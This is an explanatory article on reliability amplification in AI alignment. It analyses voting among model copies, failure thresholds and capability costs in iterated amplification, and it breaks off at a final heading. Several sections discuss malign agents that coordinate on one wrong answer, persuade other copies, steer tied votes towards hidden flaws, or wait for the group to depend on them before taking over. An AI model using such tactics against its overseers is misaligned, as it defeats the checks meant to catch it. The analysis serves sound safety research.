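# Failure thresholds and capability costs in reliability amplification

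## How combining AI calls multiplies errors, and what voting can undo

Reliability amplification is a way to make an AI system fail less often by running several copies of it and combining their answers, most simply by a vote. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to build AI systems that act as their users intend), posed the problem in 2016 as part of a plan to build a very capable system out of many runs of a weaker and more trustworthy one. Such a system inherits the errors of its parts and tends to multiply them. Voting is the obvious fix, since designers of fault-tolerant computers have long run a computation three times and kept the majority result.

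Voting helps only if each copy of the AI model is reliable enough, and it uses effort that the copies could have spent on the task. A *call* is one run of the model on one prompt, and the *failure probability*, ε, is the chance that the call gives a bad result. The *failure threshold* of a voting scheme is the value of ε above which voting stops helping or makes matters worse.

### The systems that need the votes

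*Capability amplification* means combining many calls to a weak agent into a slower system that can do more than the agent alone. In *Capability amplification*, Paul Christiano (2016) gives the example of a model that cannot tell whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks the model how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms). From these answers, the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. Christiano imagines a time limit of one day and a model that takes one second per run, which allows 86,400 calls even if they run one after another.

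A system that takes a day to answer is of little practical use. *Distillation* removes the delay by training a fast model to reproduce the slow system's answers. Developers then amplify the fast model and repeat the process. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, ran this loop on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. An expert split each question into subquestions, the current model answered them, the expert combined the answers, and the model trained on the results. (The expert was a hand-written algorithm, so the experiments did not test whether people can split up real questions.) The model learned almost as quickly as one trained directly on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. The fast model also trains on the slow system's wrong answers, and unless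 training happens to smooth out these errors, they carry over into the next round.

Repeating the two steps many times leads, in theory, towards a structure that Christiano calls HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person receives a question and may pass subquestions to copies of themselves, who may pass smaller subquestions to further copies, until the questions are easy enough to answer directly. Each person then uses the answers they get back to answer their own question. For example, a mathematician who could prove a theorem given two lemmas would ask a copy of herself to prove each lemma. In any real version, models stand in for the people, and their calls form a tree. The number of lower-level answers that one call combines is the *branching factor*, b. With b = 10 and ten levels, the tree contains more than a billion calls.

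### Ten calls at one per cent

Suppose a system combines ten calls, each is independently bad 1% of the time, and one bad call spoils the whole result. The probability that all ten calls are good is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so the result is bad 9.6% of the time. CeSIA, the French Centre for AI Safety, uses this example in its textbook to explain why amplification must be paired with another technique. If a system combines n calls and each is bad with probability ε, the result is bad with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is close to nε when nε is small.

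The failure probability compounds over rounds. If distillation yields a fast model that fails 9.6% of the time, the next system, built from ten calls to that model, fails 63% of the time. One more round raises the figure above 99.99%. Long computations are at risk even when each call is very reliable. At one failure in a million calls, the day-long computation of 86,400 calls would still go wrong about 8% of the time.

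The 9.6% figure assumes that one bad call spoils the final answer. If the model had answered 36 grams for salt instead of 360, the final ratio would have been off by a factor of ten, and the other two answers would not have revealed the mistake. But a person who cooks might notice that 36 grams is implausible, and a wrong answer to a subquestion that turns out not to matter does no harm. So 9.6% is pessimistic for a system whose combining step can sometimes recognize implausible answers.

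### A majority of three

Now put the same question to three copies and keep the answer that at least two of them give. Assume that the question has two possible answers, that each copy fails with probability ε, and that the copies fail independently, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of another neither more nor less likely. The vote goes wrong if exactly two copies fail, which can happen in three ways with probability ε²(1 − ε) each, or if all three do, with probability ε³. Together:

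3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³

Subtracting this from ε gives ε(1 − ε)(1 − 2ε), the amount by which voting reduces the error rate of a single call. It is positive when ε is between 0 and 1/2 and negative when ε is between 1/2 and 1, so the failure threshold is 1/2. Using more copies doesn't change the threshold, but it lowers the error rate further when ε is below 1/2 and raises it further when ε is above 1/2, as the column for fifteen copies shows.

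| Failure probability of one call (ε) | Majority of three fails | Majority of fifteen fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | less than one time in a trillion |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.003% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 21.3% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 78.7% |

Voting helps much more when the error rate is low. At ε = 1%, using a vote of three calls instead of a single call cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 34. At ε = 40%, it cuts the failure rate by less than five percentage points. In the ten-call system with ε = 1%, replacing each call with a vote of three takes thirty calls and lowers the failure rate of the whole system from 9.6% to 0.3%, which is below the 1% rate of a single call.

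All of these figures, including the ε² chance that two given copies both fail, assume that failures are independent. But copies of one model share their weights and training data, so their errors may coincide more often than this assumption allows. In that case, voting helps less than the table shows.

### Many possible answers

The threshold of 1/2 applies to questions with two possible answers, where all wrong calls must give the same answer. With more possible answers, the wrong calls can split among several, so the right answer may win without a majority.

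McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987) worked this out in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, as part of NASA-funded research on software in which several teams independently write versions of the same program, which then vote on each output. In their model, the output has r possible values. Each version gives the right value with probability p = 1 − ε and each of the r − 1 wrong values with probability q = (1 − p)/(r − 1). The voter takes the most frequent output and breaks ties at random, a rule now usually called plurality voting. With eleven versions and three possible outputs, for example, the right output might get five votes and the others three each. Plurality voting would pick the right output, but a strict majority rule would fail because it requires six votes.

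The proof tracks the odds that an output is correct, given how many versions agree on it. Each additional agreeing version multiplies those odds by p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p)). This factor exceeds 1 exactly when p > q, which becomes p > 1/r after substituting for q. Adding versions drives the reliability of the vote towards 1 when p is above 1/r and lowers it when p is below. The equivalent threshold for failure probability is 1 − 1/r, which is one half for two possible answers, two thirds for three and nine tenths for ten.

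Their tables show the effect for three possible outputs. With plurality voting, versions that are right 40% of the time reach 47.1% accuracy with seven votes and 53.4% with fifteen. Under a strict majority rule, the same versions fall to 29.0% and 21.3%. For versions that are right 30% of the time, just below the threshold of one third, plurality voting also lowers accuracy, to 26.8% with seven votes and 24.2% with fifteen.

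The same logic holds for language models, whose free-form answers can take many values. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) notes that an answer that appears only 20% of the time can win the vote if the other 80% are all different, and treats the two-answer case as the worst case. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) gives the general condition without assuming that wrong answers are equally likely. For a vote over many samples to be reliable, the right answer must be the model's single most likely answer. If a wrong answer is more likely, the chance of a correct vote goes to zero as the number of samples grows. Prompting a model for more varied solutions therefore may not help a vote, and it can hurt if it makes the right answer less likely than a wrong one.

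But the threshold depends on how the errors cluster, so it can't be read off from the number of possible answers. McAllister and colleagues simulated five versions that were each right 95% of the time. With four possible outputs and evenly spread errors, the plurality vote failed in 0.006% of cases. With eleven possible outputs but 99.91% of errors landing on the same wrong one, it failed in 0.116%, no better than a strict majority. For conservative estimates, they advise setting r, the number of possible outputs, to 2. This seems right for language models too, since copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes.

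### Mistakes and malign failures

A call can go bad because it contains an honest error, here called a *mistake*, or because the agent making it is working against the user's interests, which is called a *malign failure*. The formula 3ε² − 2ε³ covers both if each copy goes bad independently, has exactly one vote, and cannot influence the other copies or the count.

These conditions are harder to assume for malign failures. Mistakes may scatter over many wrong answers, but malign copies that share an aim would have reason to back the same one, and they need not even communicate if it is clear which answer does the most damage. If they do back the same answer, the threshold rises from 1/r back to 1/2. If the copies discuss the question before they vote, as they do in Christiano's scheme, a malign copy can also try to persuade the others. The assumption that one bad call spoils the whole result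 looked pessimistic for mistakes, but it is much more realistic for an agent that shapes its answer to get past whoever combines the results.

Malign failure worries Christiano most. In his essay *Universality and security amplification*, he uses himself as the example. A group of copies of him would normally cooperate honestly with its user, but on one day in a million a copy might be seized by an urge to destroy the world. The task is to combine such copies into a group that has the urge on only one day in a billion. For three copies and an ideal vote, the formula would give about one day in 330 billion, so his target leaves plenty of room for imperfect votes.

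### Failures that an input triggers

In that example the bad day comes at random. Christiano contrasts it with a clever argument that persuades a copy of him to sabotage the group's work. Because the input causes this failure, ten copies shown the argument would all sabotage the work, and a vote among them would offer no protection.

The arithmetic needs a small correction to account for this. The ε in the formula is the failure probability on one particular input, not an average over many inputs. For example, three models could each fail on 10% of calls overall.

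| How the failures are spread | One call fails | Two calls on the same input both fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input fails 10% of the time | 10% | 1% | 2.8% |
| One input in ten always fails, the rest never | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One input in eight fails 80% of the time, the rest never | 10% | 8% | 11.2% |

Voting makes the first model more accurate, leaves the second unchanged and makes the third less accurate, although all three would score the same on a test that calls each model once per question. The middle column shows how one might distinguish them. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no decisions, the success rate of single calls and the rate at which two calls are both right together set upper and lower limits on the accuracy of a vote of any size. These limits don't determine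 the exact accuracy, since the third model has fewer double failures than the second but still does worse under a vote of three.

Inputs of the third kind are common in measurements on real models. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, judge whether coding agents had met each item on a list of criteria, with nine runs per item. On 80.2% of the items, the model was right more often than not, and voting raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. On the other 19.8%, voting lowered accuracy, as the formula predicts. Accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and 2.4% with seven. It was zero with nine votes, but this means little because the same nine runs had determined which items went into the group.

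Voting does harm more often on harder questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, on 198 difficult science problems. Majority voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen and on 65.7% for Llama. (The 95% interval for Qwen starts at 49.5%, so we can't be quite sure that voting hurt on most problems for that model.) Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few problems gained as much as 66 or 70 points. The averages alone would therefore give the false impression that voting was mildly useful throughout. Stronger models would presumably have fewer problems below the threshold at which voting starts to help, but voting would still lower accuracy on those that remained.

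Christiano assigns failures of this sort to a separate problem, *security amplification*, where the goal is to combine agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one member. He proposes breaking a question into pieces so simple that no single copy ever sees the argument that would corrupt it. Reliability amplification deals with the remaining failures, which occur at random, and assumes the agent's ε is small on every input it will face.

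## Christiano's scheme of three agents who deliberate and vote

In October 2016, Christiano proposed a voting scheme to deal with failures that occur at random. Unlike the copies in a simple majority vote, his three agents talk to each other before voting, and each may approve proposals other than its own. Majority voting relies on good agents giving the same answer, but on an open-ended task they will often suggest different things.

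### What the vote has to achieve

A *policy* is a rule that determines what an agent does given what it has observed. Christiano aims for a *benign* policy, roughly one that never works against the user. He describes a fallible AI as a probability distribution over policies, from which an agent's policy is drawn at random.

This distribution is *ε-close* to a benign policy if its total variation distance from some benign distribution is at most ε. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For example, if a benign agent never commits sabotage, an agent drawn from an ε-close distribution does so with probability at most ε. Christiano suggests picturing a mixture that yields an aligned agent with probability 1 − ε and an adversary with probability ε. This picture is pessimistic, since an agent that departs from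 benign behaviour might just be making a mistake.

The problem is to turn an ε-close distribution into one that is δ-close to a benign policy of similar capability, where δ is much smaller than ε. The new system may run the original agents any number of times, but it must respond within some time limit, such as a day. The problem would be trivial without the requirement of similar capability, because a program that refuses every request never sabotages anything.

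Here, ε is the chance that an agent is bad, and a bad agent can stay bad for as long as the group works together. For a single decision, this is the same as the chance of a bad decision, but the distinction matters a lot when the group makes several decisions in a row.

### The vote, step by step

Christiano first describes a single decision. The system draws three agents, A, B and C, from the distribution. They talk for a while, and then each proposes an action. They then hold an approval vote, in which each agent may approve any number of the three proposals. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and the system breaks ties at random.

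If all three agents are good, any of their proposals is acceptable. If two or three are bad, they hold the majority, and Christiano accepts that the group will fail. At ε = 1%, this happens in about 0.03% of groups. Groups with exactly one bad agent are about a hundred times as common, at 2.9%, so the scheme's value depends mostly on what happens in them.

Suppose that C is the bad agent and approves only its own proposal. The result depends on how A and B vote:

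- If A and B approve each other's proposals and reject C's, the two good proposals get two approvals each and C's gets one. C loses.
- If A and B approve only their own proposals, all three tie with one approval each, and C's proposal wins a third of the time.
- If A and B approve each other's proposals but A also approves C's by mistake, all three tie with two approvals, and C's proposal again wins a third of the time.
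- If both A and B approve C's proposal, it gets three approvals and wins.

Picking at random in all of these cases would leave the failure rate at about ε, because about 3ε of groups contain one bad agent and a random pick would choose its proposal a third of the time. Christiano hopes that good agents can recognize each other, or recognize good actions, better than chance. Any non-negligible advantage would reduce the failure rate, and repeating the procedure could reduce it much further.

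Christiano added the vote to the published code for ALBA, his outline of a training process that alternates amplification with distillation. The code applies the vote just before it combines the agents into an HCH tree. He moved reliability amplification in his list of open issues from the things that "will fail" to those that need improvement. He reported no measurement of how well good agents recognize each other.

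### How well the good agents must judge

Christiano gives no formula for the failure threshold, but his description is enough to derive one. Let *recognition failure*, q, be the chance that two good agents end up with the bad proposal when the third agent is bad. Assume also that the three agents are good or bad independently, and that the group always fails when two or three are bad. The group's failure probability is then

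3ε(1 − ε)²q + 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³

The first term covers groups with one bad agent, and the other two terms cover groups with two or three. Voting helps if the total is less than ε. Dividing by ε and rearranging gives

3q(1 − ε)² < (1 − ε)(1 − 2ε)

and dividing by 1 − ε then gives

ε < (1 − 3q)/(2 − 3q)

When q = 0, the good agents always recognize a bad proposal, and the threshold is 1/2, as in a majority vote between two answers. As q rises, the threshold falls slowly at first and then quickly, reaching zero at q = 1/3, the value a random pick would give.

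| Recognition failure (q) | Failure threshold | Group fails at ε = 1% | Group fails at ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.32% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.62% | 0.06% |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.91% | 0.09% |
| 1/3 | 0 | 1.01% | 0.1001% |

The threshold is not very demanding, since at q = 0.2 voting can still help agents that are bad more than a quarter of the time. With perfect recognition, making the agents ten times as reliable makes the group a hundred times as reliable, because the group fails only when at least two agents are bad. With q = 0.1, the same improvement makes the group only about ten times as reliable, because when ε is small, almost all failures come from groups in which a single bad agent got its way, and the failure rate is close to 3qε.

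Christiano expected something like this. He considers a reduction from ε to a multiple of ε² basically the best case. He thinks the group's failure rate is more likely to stay proportional to ε, and hopes the constant will be very small. In the formula above, that constant is 3q.

The difference is large in Christiano's example of a copy of himself who goes bad on one day in a million. With q = 0.1, voting reduces the failure rate only to one day in 3.3 million. His target is one in a billion, which a perfect vote would easily meet.

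To reach the target, we can repeat the procedure, treating each group of three as a single agent and having three groups vote. At q = 0.1, each round leaves about 30% of the failures, so the target takes six rounds and 3⁶ = 729 agents. At q = 0.2 it takes fourteen rounds and 4.8 million agents, and at q = 0.3 it takes 66 rounds and about 3 × 10³¹ agents. These figures assume that groups judge each other's proposals as well as single agents do. So although any q below 1/3 is enough in principle, in practice q probably needs to be 0.1 or less.

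How good must the agents' judgement be to achieve that? Suppose that good agents always approve each other's proposals but each also approves a bad one with probability m, independently of the other. The bad proposal wins outright if both approve it, and a third of the time if only one does, so

q = m² + 2m(1 − m)/3 = m(2 + m)/3

For m = 10%, q is 7%. q reaches 1/3 when m is about 41%. If the two agents always fall for the same bad proposals, q equals the error rate m. That assumption seems safer for copies of one model.

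The scheme does worse if the good agents don't always approve each other's proposals. Suppose each independently approves a good proposal from another agent half of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. Then q is 38%, so the group does worse than a random pick even though the good agents have some ability to tell good proposals from bad, and voting does harm at every value of ε. This is because the bad agent withholds its approval from the others, so each good proposal can be approved by only one other agent, while the bad proposal can be approved by two. Christiano's claim that any non-negligible advantage is enough is therefore right if the advantage is in the final outcome (q below 1/3), but not if it is only in the individual judgements. Good agents could limit the damage by approving only proposals they are fairly sure about.

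### Ninety-nine good answers and one bad one

Ordinary redundant computing relies on all uncorrupted copies agreeing on a single correct result. Many of the questions Christiano has in mind have no single correct answer. There may be dozens of acceptable ways to write an email or design a bridge, and two good agents may well choose different ones.

Christiano's example is a question with 99 good answers and one bad answer, where each agent picks one of the 100 at random. If the agents with good answers cannot agree with each other at all, there may be no way to tell the bad answer from the good ones, and no scheme can bring the failure probability below 1%. Three agents would give three different answers 97% of the time. Adding agents doesn't help, because every answer would get about the same number of votes.

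With slightly different numbers, a plurality vote would be disastrous. Suppose agents choose the bad answer 2% of the time and spread the other 98% evenly over the good answers, so that each good answer gets just under 1% of the votes. The bad answer is then the most popular, and with enough agents, a plurality vote would almost always choose it.

This is a good reason to use approval voting. An agent that has proposed one good answer can also approve another, so good answers no longer have to split the vote. But this works only if agents can recognize good answers that they wouldn't have given themselves. Christiano concludes that reliability amplification is impossible without some assumption of this kind, which his first statement of the problem doesn't include.

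The discussion before the vote is supposed to let the good agents negotiate a consensus. How much it helps presumably depends on the task. Two agents can check each other's proofs even if they would have proved the theorem differently, but comparing two business strategies is harder, and a bad strategy may look no worse than a good one.

### Agents of unequal ability

The scheme also needs agents of roughly equal ability, and Christiano thinks any scheme probably does. Suppose an agent drawn from the distribution is a friendly human with probability 1 − ε and a malicious superintelligence with probability ε. In a group of two humans and one superintelligence, the superintelligence is likely to have far more influence over the outcome than one vote in three. In the formula, q would be close to 1. Voting would then nearly triple the failure rate, since a fraction of about 3ε of groups would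 contain a superintelligence.

A strong adversary can do harm even if its own proposal is never accepted. When the two good agents, A and B, approve each other's proposals and reject C's, their proposals tie with two approvals each. C can then decide which one is accepted by approving it. Christiano argues that if C is no smarter than A and B, they can counteract this by favouring the better action. But if C is much smarter, it can choose the proposal with a flaw that A and B cannot see.

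For example, suppose each good proposal has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw. A group that chooses at random between two such proposals picks a flawed one 5% of the time. If C can see the flaws and always steers the group towards a flawed proposal when there is one, this rises to 9.75%, the chance that at least one of the two is flawed. The effect on the average is small, because at ε = 1% only about 3% of groups contain a bad agent. But no improvement in q would prevent this steering, since the group has already correctly rejected the bad agent's own proposal.

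Copies of a single model should meet this requirement fairly well, but groups of different models may not, particularly if one is much newer than the others.

### Less time to think

Running a computation three times normally takes three times as much computing power and leaves each copy's work unchanged. In Christiano's scheme, each agent must also argue about the proposals and criticize the others' choices, so it has less time to think about its own. If the group has an hour and spends twenty minutes on discussion, each agent has forty minutes to choose its action instead of sixty. Running more agents in parallel does not give each agent more time to think.

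This loss is the *capability cost*, written Δ. Christiano was not sure whether capability amplification adds more capability than voting takes away.

The loss of capability is tied to q because good agents need the discussion time to examine each other's proposals. Cutting the discussion to five minutes would improve the proposals but would probably also let more bad ones through. Longer discussion may not always reduce q, since it also gives the bad agent more time to persuade the others. Later schemes avoid some of this by having separate checkers approve the proposals. Each task may have a best discussion length, which would have to be found by experiment.

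### Decisions in sequence

Most useful work requires more than one decision, and holding a fresh vote at each step doesn't work well. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, are writing a large program. Each comes up with a reasonable design, but the three designs are quite different. Each agent proposes the first piece of code that its design calls for, and the group votes for A's.

Choosing A's first action in effect commits the group to A, because the second piece of code has to fit A's design, which only A fully understands. B and C can still vote, but they can't tell whether A's next proposal serves the design or undermines it, and they can't take over if A fails.

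A patient adversary could exploit this by proposing a good design and a good first piece of code, which the others would be right to approve, and waiting until the group depended on the adversary. If the group picks at random among three good first steps, the adversary ends up in charge a third of the time. About 3ε of groups contain one adversary, so the chance that one takes over is about ε, the same as for a single agent. The first vote would therefore not reduce the risk, even if the good agents never approved a bad proposal.

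Christiano's solution relies on a stronger assumption. For any *private state* an agent could build up (the plans, reasoning and notes behind its actions), the agents must be able to jointly develop a consensus version that serves the same function. In the programming example, they would agree on one design that all three understood before writing any code, so that B and C could carry on if A failed. Christiano adds that consensus between pairs of agents would also be enough, as long as the third agent could arbitrate if the two later disagreed.

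It's not obvious that agents can always do this. A design document is easy to share, but a good programmer's sense of which parts of the program are fragile is much harder to write down. Building the consensus also takes time, which adds to the capability cost. The threshold derived above covers single decisions, so it applies to a sequence only if the agents keep such a shared state throughout.

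### Objections from readers

The proposal appeared again on an online forum in early 2019, where readers questioned several of its assumptions. One commenter said that the scheme seems to need a small failure probability on every input. Christiano agreed and said that his definition already requires this, because a benign policy must be benign for all inputs.

The same commenter then raised a harder problem. The commenter understood the scheme as a way to prevent agents from becoming *incorrigible*, or resisting correction by their users. Incorrigibility would be a property of an agent's motivation, not of its response to a particular question. One would expect an agent to become incorrigible because of some input, not at random. But if the system only gives its agents inputs small enough to be safe, it's unclear why any probability of failure would remain.

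Christiano's reply about the definition doesn't answer this, because he explains which failures the scheme covers but not where they come from. The failures have at least two possible sources, with different consequences for the vote.

One source of the failure probability ε is chance in training. Two training runs that start from different random settings can produce different models, and perhaps one in a hundred would turn out malign. But a developer who trains one model and runs it three times has sampled only one training outcome. The three copies are either all good or all bad, so the vote fails with probability ε, the same as a single agent. To get three independent samples, the developer would have to train three models separately.

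The other source is chance in how a model produces its answers. Language models usually pick each word at random from a list of likely ones, so a model that almost always behaves well might occasionally pick a word that leads to a bad answer. In this case, three runs of the same model are separate random draws, so the vote can help.

Another commenter made the related objection that the scheme relies on independent results and that combining three identical agents is useless. This is true of agents that always behave identically. For copies of one model, it depends on how much of ε comes from each source. Let ρ, the *shared-error correlation*, measure how strongly the failures of different copies coincide. In a simple model, one draw decides whether all three agents are good or bad with probability ρ, and otherwise each agent has its own draw. The group then fails with probability ρε + (1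 − ρ) times the failure probability for a group of independent agents.

At ε = 1% and q = 0.1, a ρ of 0.2 raises the group's failure rate from 0.32% to 0.46%. At q = 0, it raises the rate from 0.03% to 0.22%, so most of the benefit of perfect recognition disappears. In this model, the threshold stays the same as long as ρ is below 1, because shared draws leave the failure rate at ε. But voting cannot bring the group's failure rate below ρε, however well the good agents judge.

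The objection seems right about perfect copies but too strong for imperfect ones. It also points to a conflict between the scheme's requirements. A developer would want the agents to differ as much as possible, with different training data and perhaps different designs, to make their failures more independent. But agents that differ more are less likely to have equal abilities, and may find it harder to recognize each other's good proposals or agree on a shared plan.

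The first commenter also asked whether the scheme would still be needed if techniques for improving worst-case performance worked perfectly. One such technique is to search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. If this brought ε to zero, the vote would be unnecessary.

Unless every failure is eliminated, the vote is still needed, because amplification multiplies those that remain. A vote could reduce these failures if they were random. But if they were triggered by rare inputs that the search had missed, all three agents would fail together.

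Christiano describes a case in which training already provides some of the reliability. Suppose an agent learns by trial and error, and its reward, between 0 and 1, depends on the approval of an overseer who fails 1% of the time. The failures change the average reward for any action by at most 0.01, so a terrible action would still earn far less than a good one, and the agent should learn to avoid it, though an agent that learns imperfectly may still make some bad decisions. An agent that learns by imitating the overseer doesn't get this protection, because a perfect imitator would copy the bad 1% too. Christiano considers reliability amplification completely necessary for systems trained by imitation, since their reliability would otherwise fall with every round of capability amplification.

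## Alternating voting with capability amplification over many training rounds

If each round of capability amplification makes a system trained by imitation less reliable, voting has to be part of the training loop. Voting makes a system more reliable but less capable, and capability amplification does the reverse. Christiano hoped that developers could alternate the two in proportions that raise both capability and reliability over time.

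### The training cycle

Christiano later renamed ALBA "iterated amplification." To train an AI assistant this way, a person first trains a model to imitate how she would do the job. She then gives copies of that model parts of her work, such as scheduling a meeting or checking a client's budget, and the next model learns to imitate what she and the copies do together.

In each cycle, the developer combines b calls to the current model into a slower, more capable system. Three copies of that system vote on each answer, and the developer trains a fast model on the winning answers. That fast model is then used for the calls in the next cycle.

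A similar loop trained AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without human games. Its neural network suggests moves, a search process calls the network many times to find better ones, and the network then trains to predict the moves the search chose. But the rules of Go determine who won each game, so training eventually exposes a bad move. No comparable rules determine whether an assistant's work is correct, and an error that gets past the vote becomes training data for the next model.

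### Christiano's condition

Suppose one round of voting divides the failure probability by R and lowers capability by Δ, while one round of capability amplification multiplies the failure probability by R′ and raises capability by Δ′. After m rounds of voting and n rounds of capability amplification, capability has changed by nΔ′ − mΔ and the failure probability has been multiplied by R′ⁿ/Rᵐ.

Capability rises if m/n, the number of votes per capability round, is less than Δ′/Δ. The failure probability falls if n log R′ is less than m log R, so m/n must be greater than log R′/log R. Some value of m/n meets both requirements exactly when log R′/log R is less than Δ′/Δ. Rearranging gives Christiano's condition:

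Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R

Capability amplification must gain more capability per unit of reliability lost than voting loses per unit of reliability gained. If it does, the developer has an operating point, a setting at which a full round of amplification and voting raises both capability and reliability.

For example, suppose a capability round makes failures ten times as common and adds three units of capability, while a vote makes failures a quarter as common and removes one unit. Two votes per capability round then multiply the failure probability by 10/16 and leave a net gain of one unit. If the capability round added only 1.5 units, no mix of the two would raise capability while making failures rarer. Two votes would remove more capability than the round added, and one vote would leave failures 2.5 times as common as before.

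The condition treats R as fixed, but for an ideal vote R grows as the failure probability ε shrinks, which changes what a developer needs.

### When voting squares the failure probability

A majority of three that always recognizes a bad proposal reduces a small ε to about 3ε². Combining b calls first raises ε to about bε, if one bad call spoils the result, so a full cycle takes ε to about 3(bε)². This is less than ε when

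ε < 1/(3b²)

With ten calls per step, the threshold is 1/300, or 0.33%. (Christiano gives no such figure. This threshold, like the other numerical results below, is arithmetic from his assumptions and the voting formulas.)

| Model at the start of the cycle | After combining ten calls | After the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1% | 0.03% |
| 0.33% | about 3.3% | 0.33% |
| 1% | about 10% | 2.8% |

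If a model starts with a failure probability of 0.1%, that probability falls to 0.03% after the first cycle, 0.0027% after the second, and about 0.00002% after the third. A model that starts at 1% gets worse at a similar pace, reaching 2.8% after the first cycle and more than 80% after the third. So although a vote of three makes a single call more reliable at any failure probability below 1/2, it can't offset the failures added by a ten-call cycle, even when the model starts at 1%.

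The threshold falls sharply as b, the number of calls per step, increases. With five calls it is 1/75, so a model that fails 1% of the time would fall below it, but with a hundred calls it is 1/30,000. Voting on each call before combining the results, as Christiano's code does, raises the threshold to 1/(3b).

The analysis so far leaves out the capability lost in each vote. Christiano argues that enough rounds of capability amplification will always make up for the loss from one vote, however large. These rounds multiply the failure probability ε by a constant, but if ε is small enough, the vote more than offsets this increase by squaring ε. He concludes that with this kind of vote, the plan is "almost guaranteed to work".

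If voting greatly reduces capability, the starting model's failure probability must be very small. Suppose one vote reduces capability by as much as two and a half capability rounds increase it. The developer then needs three capability rounds per vote, which multiply the failure probability by about 1,000. For the vote to make up for this, the starting model must fail less than once in three million calls, even if agents judge each other perfectly.

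### When voting removes only a fixed share of failures

Christiano thought voting was more likely to reduce the failure probability by a constant factor. If a vote with two good agents selects the third agent's bad proposal with probability q, the failure probability after the vote is about 3qε, so R is 1/(3q). Starting with a more reliable model then no longer makes the cycle more favourable, because each vote removes the same share of failures.

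Whether an operating point exists then depends only on the constants. With b calls per capability round, the condition becomes

Δ′/Δ > log b / log(1/(3q))

For q = 0.1 and b = 10, the right side is 1.91, so a capability round must raise capability by more than 1.91 times the amount a vote lowers it.

One way to judge whether that is a lot is to measure capability by the logarithm of thinking time. A team that does as well as one agent with five times as long to think has gained log 5. Suppose each vote uses twenty minutes of every hour for discussion, which cuts thinking time by a factor of 1.5. The last column of the table shows how much more thinking time ten calls must be worth for the cycle to produce a net gain in capability.

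| Recognition failure (q) | Each vote divides failures by | Required Δ′/Δ | Ten calls must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33 | 0.66 | 1.3 times one call |
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 1.21 | 1.6 times |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.91 | 2.2 times |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 4.51 | 6.2 times |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 21.9 | about 7,000 times |

Ten calls provide at most about ten times the capability of one call, and only if the task splits perfectly. At q = 0.1, the requirement looks modest. At q = 0.2, the team must use less than 40% of its effort on splitting and recombining the work, and at q = 0.3 the cycle is hopeless. Recognition only somewhat better than chance can improve a single decision, but it isn't good enough to sustain a training cycle.

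Changing the number of calls, b, may not help. If the gain in capability is proportional to log b, as it is for a perfectly divisible task on this scale, b cancels out of the condition. Smaller steps reduce the loss of reliability and the gain in capability by the same proportion.

Even when the constants allow the cycle to work, ε must start below a threshold, because the constant factor is an approximation that ignores groups with two or three bad agents. By this approximation, ten calls followed by two rounds of voting at q = 0.1 multiply the failure probability by 0.9. With the full formula, a model that starts at 0.01% improves to 0.0091%, one that starts at 0.1% improves only to 0.099%, and one that starts at 1% worsens to 2.0%.

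### Failures that distillation adds

Christiano notes that the reliability of the human overseer and of the training process limits how reliable the system can become. A trained model will sometimes fail where the slow system would have succeeded. Let δ now stand for the failure probability that each distillation adds. With an ideal vote, one cycle takes ε to about

3b²ε² + δ

The failure probability settles only if some value of ε stays the same under this formula. The equation 3b²ε² − ε + δ = 0 has a real solution only when

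δ ≤ 1/(12b²)

With ten calls, the limit is 1/1,200, or about 0.083%. Below that limit, the equation has two solutions. Failures settle at the smaller one, and the larger one is the new threshold for the starting model.

| Failures added by each distillation (δ) | Failures settle at | Starting model must fail less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.010% | 0.32% |
| 0.05% | 0.061% | 0.27% |
| 0.083% | 0.17% | 0.17% |
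| 0.1% | no stable level | no starting level works |

A distillation step that introduces a failure in one answer out of a thousand is therefore too unreliable for a ten-call cycle. Failures grow slowly at first, so a developer who watched only the first nine cycles might well think the failure rate was levelling off. Under the exact formulas, a model that starts with a 0.1% failure rate and gains another 0.1 percentage points from each distillation fails 0.28% of the time after nine cycles, 2.5% after fourteen and 84% after sixteen.

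If voting removes only a fixed share of failures, the limit can be even tighter. In the cycle with q = 0.1 and two votes, each cycle removes only a tenth of the existing failures, so the failure probability should settle at ten times δ. This happens only if δ is below about 0.003%. Above that, groups with two or three bad agents cause enough additional failures to keep the probability rising. A third vote would lower the failure probability to about 1.4 times δ when δ is small, but would sacrifice more capability.

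Smaller steps relax the limit. With an ideal vote, δ can be as high as 0.33% with five calls and about 2% with two. However, smaller steps require more cycles to reach the same capability, and each cycle adds a distillation and a vote.

### One scale and four constants

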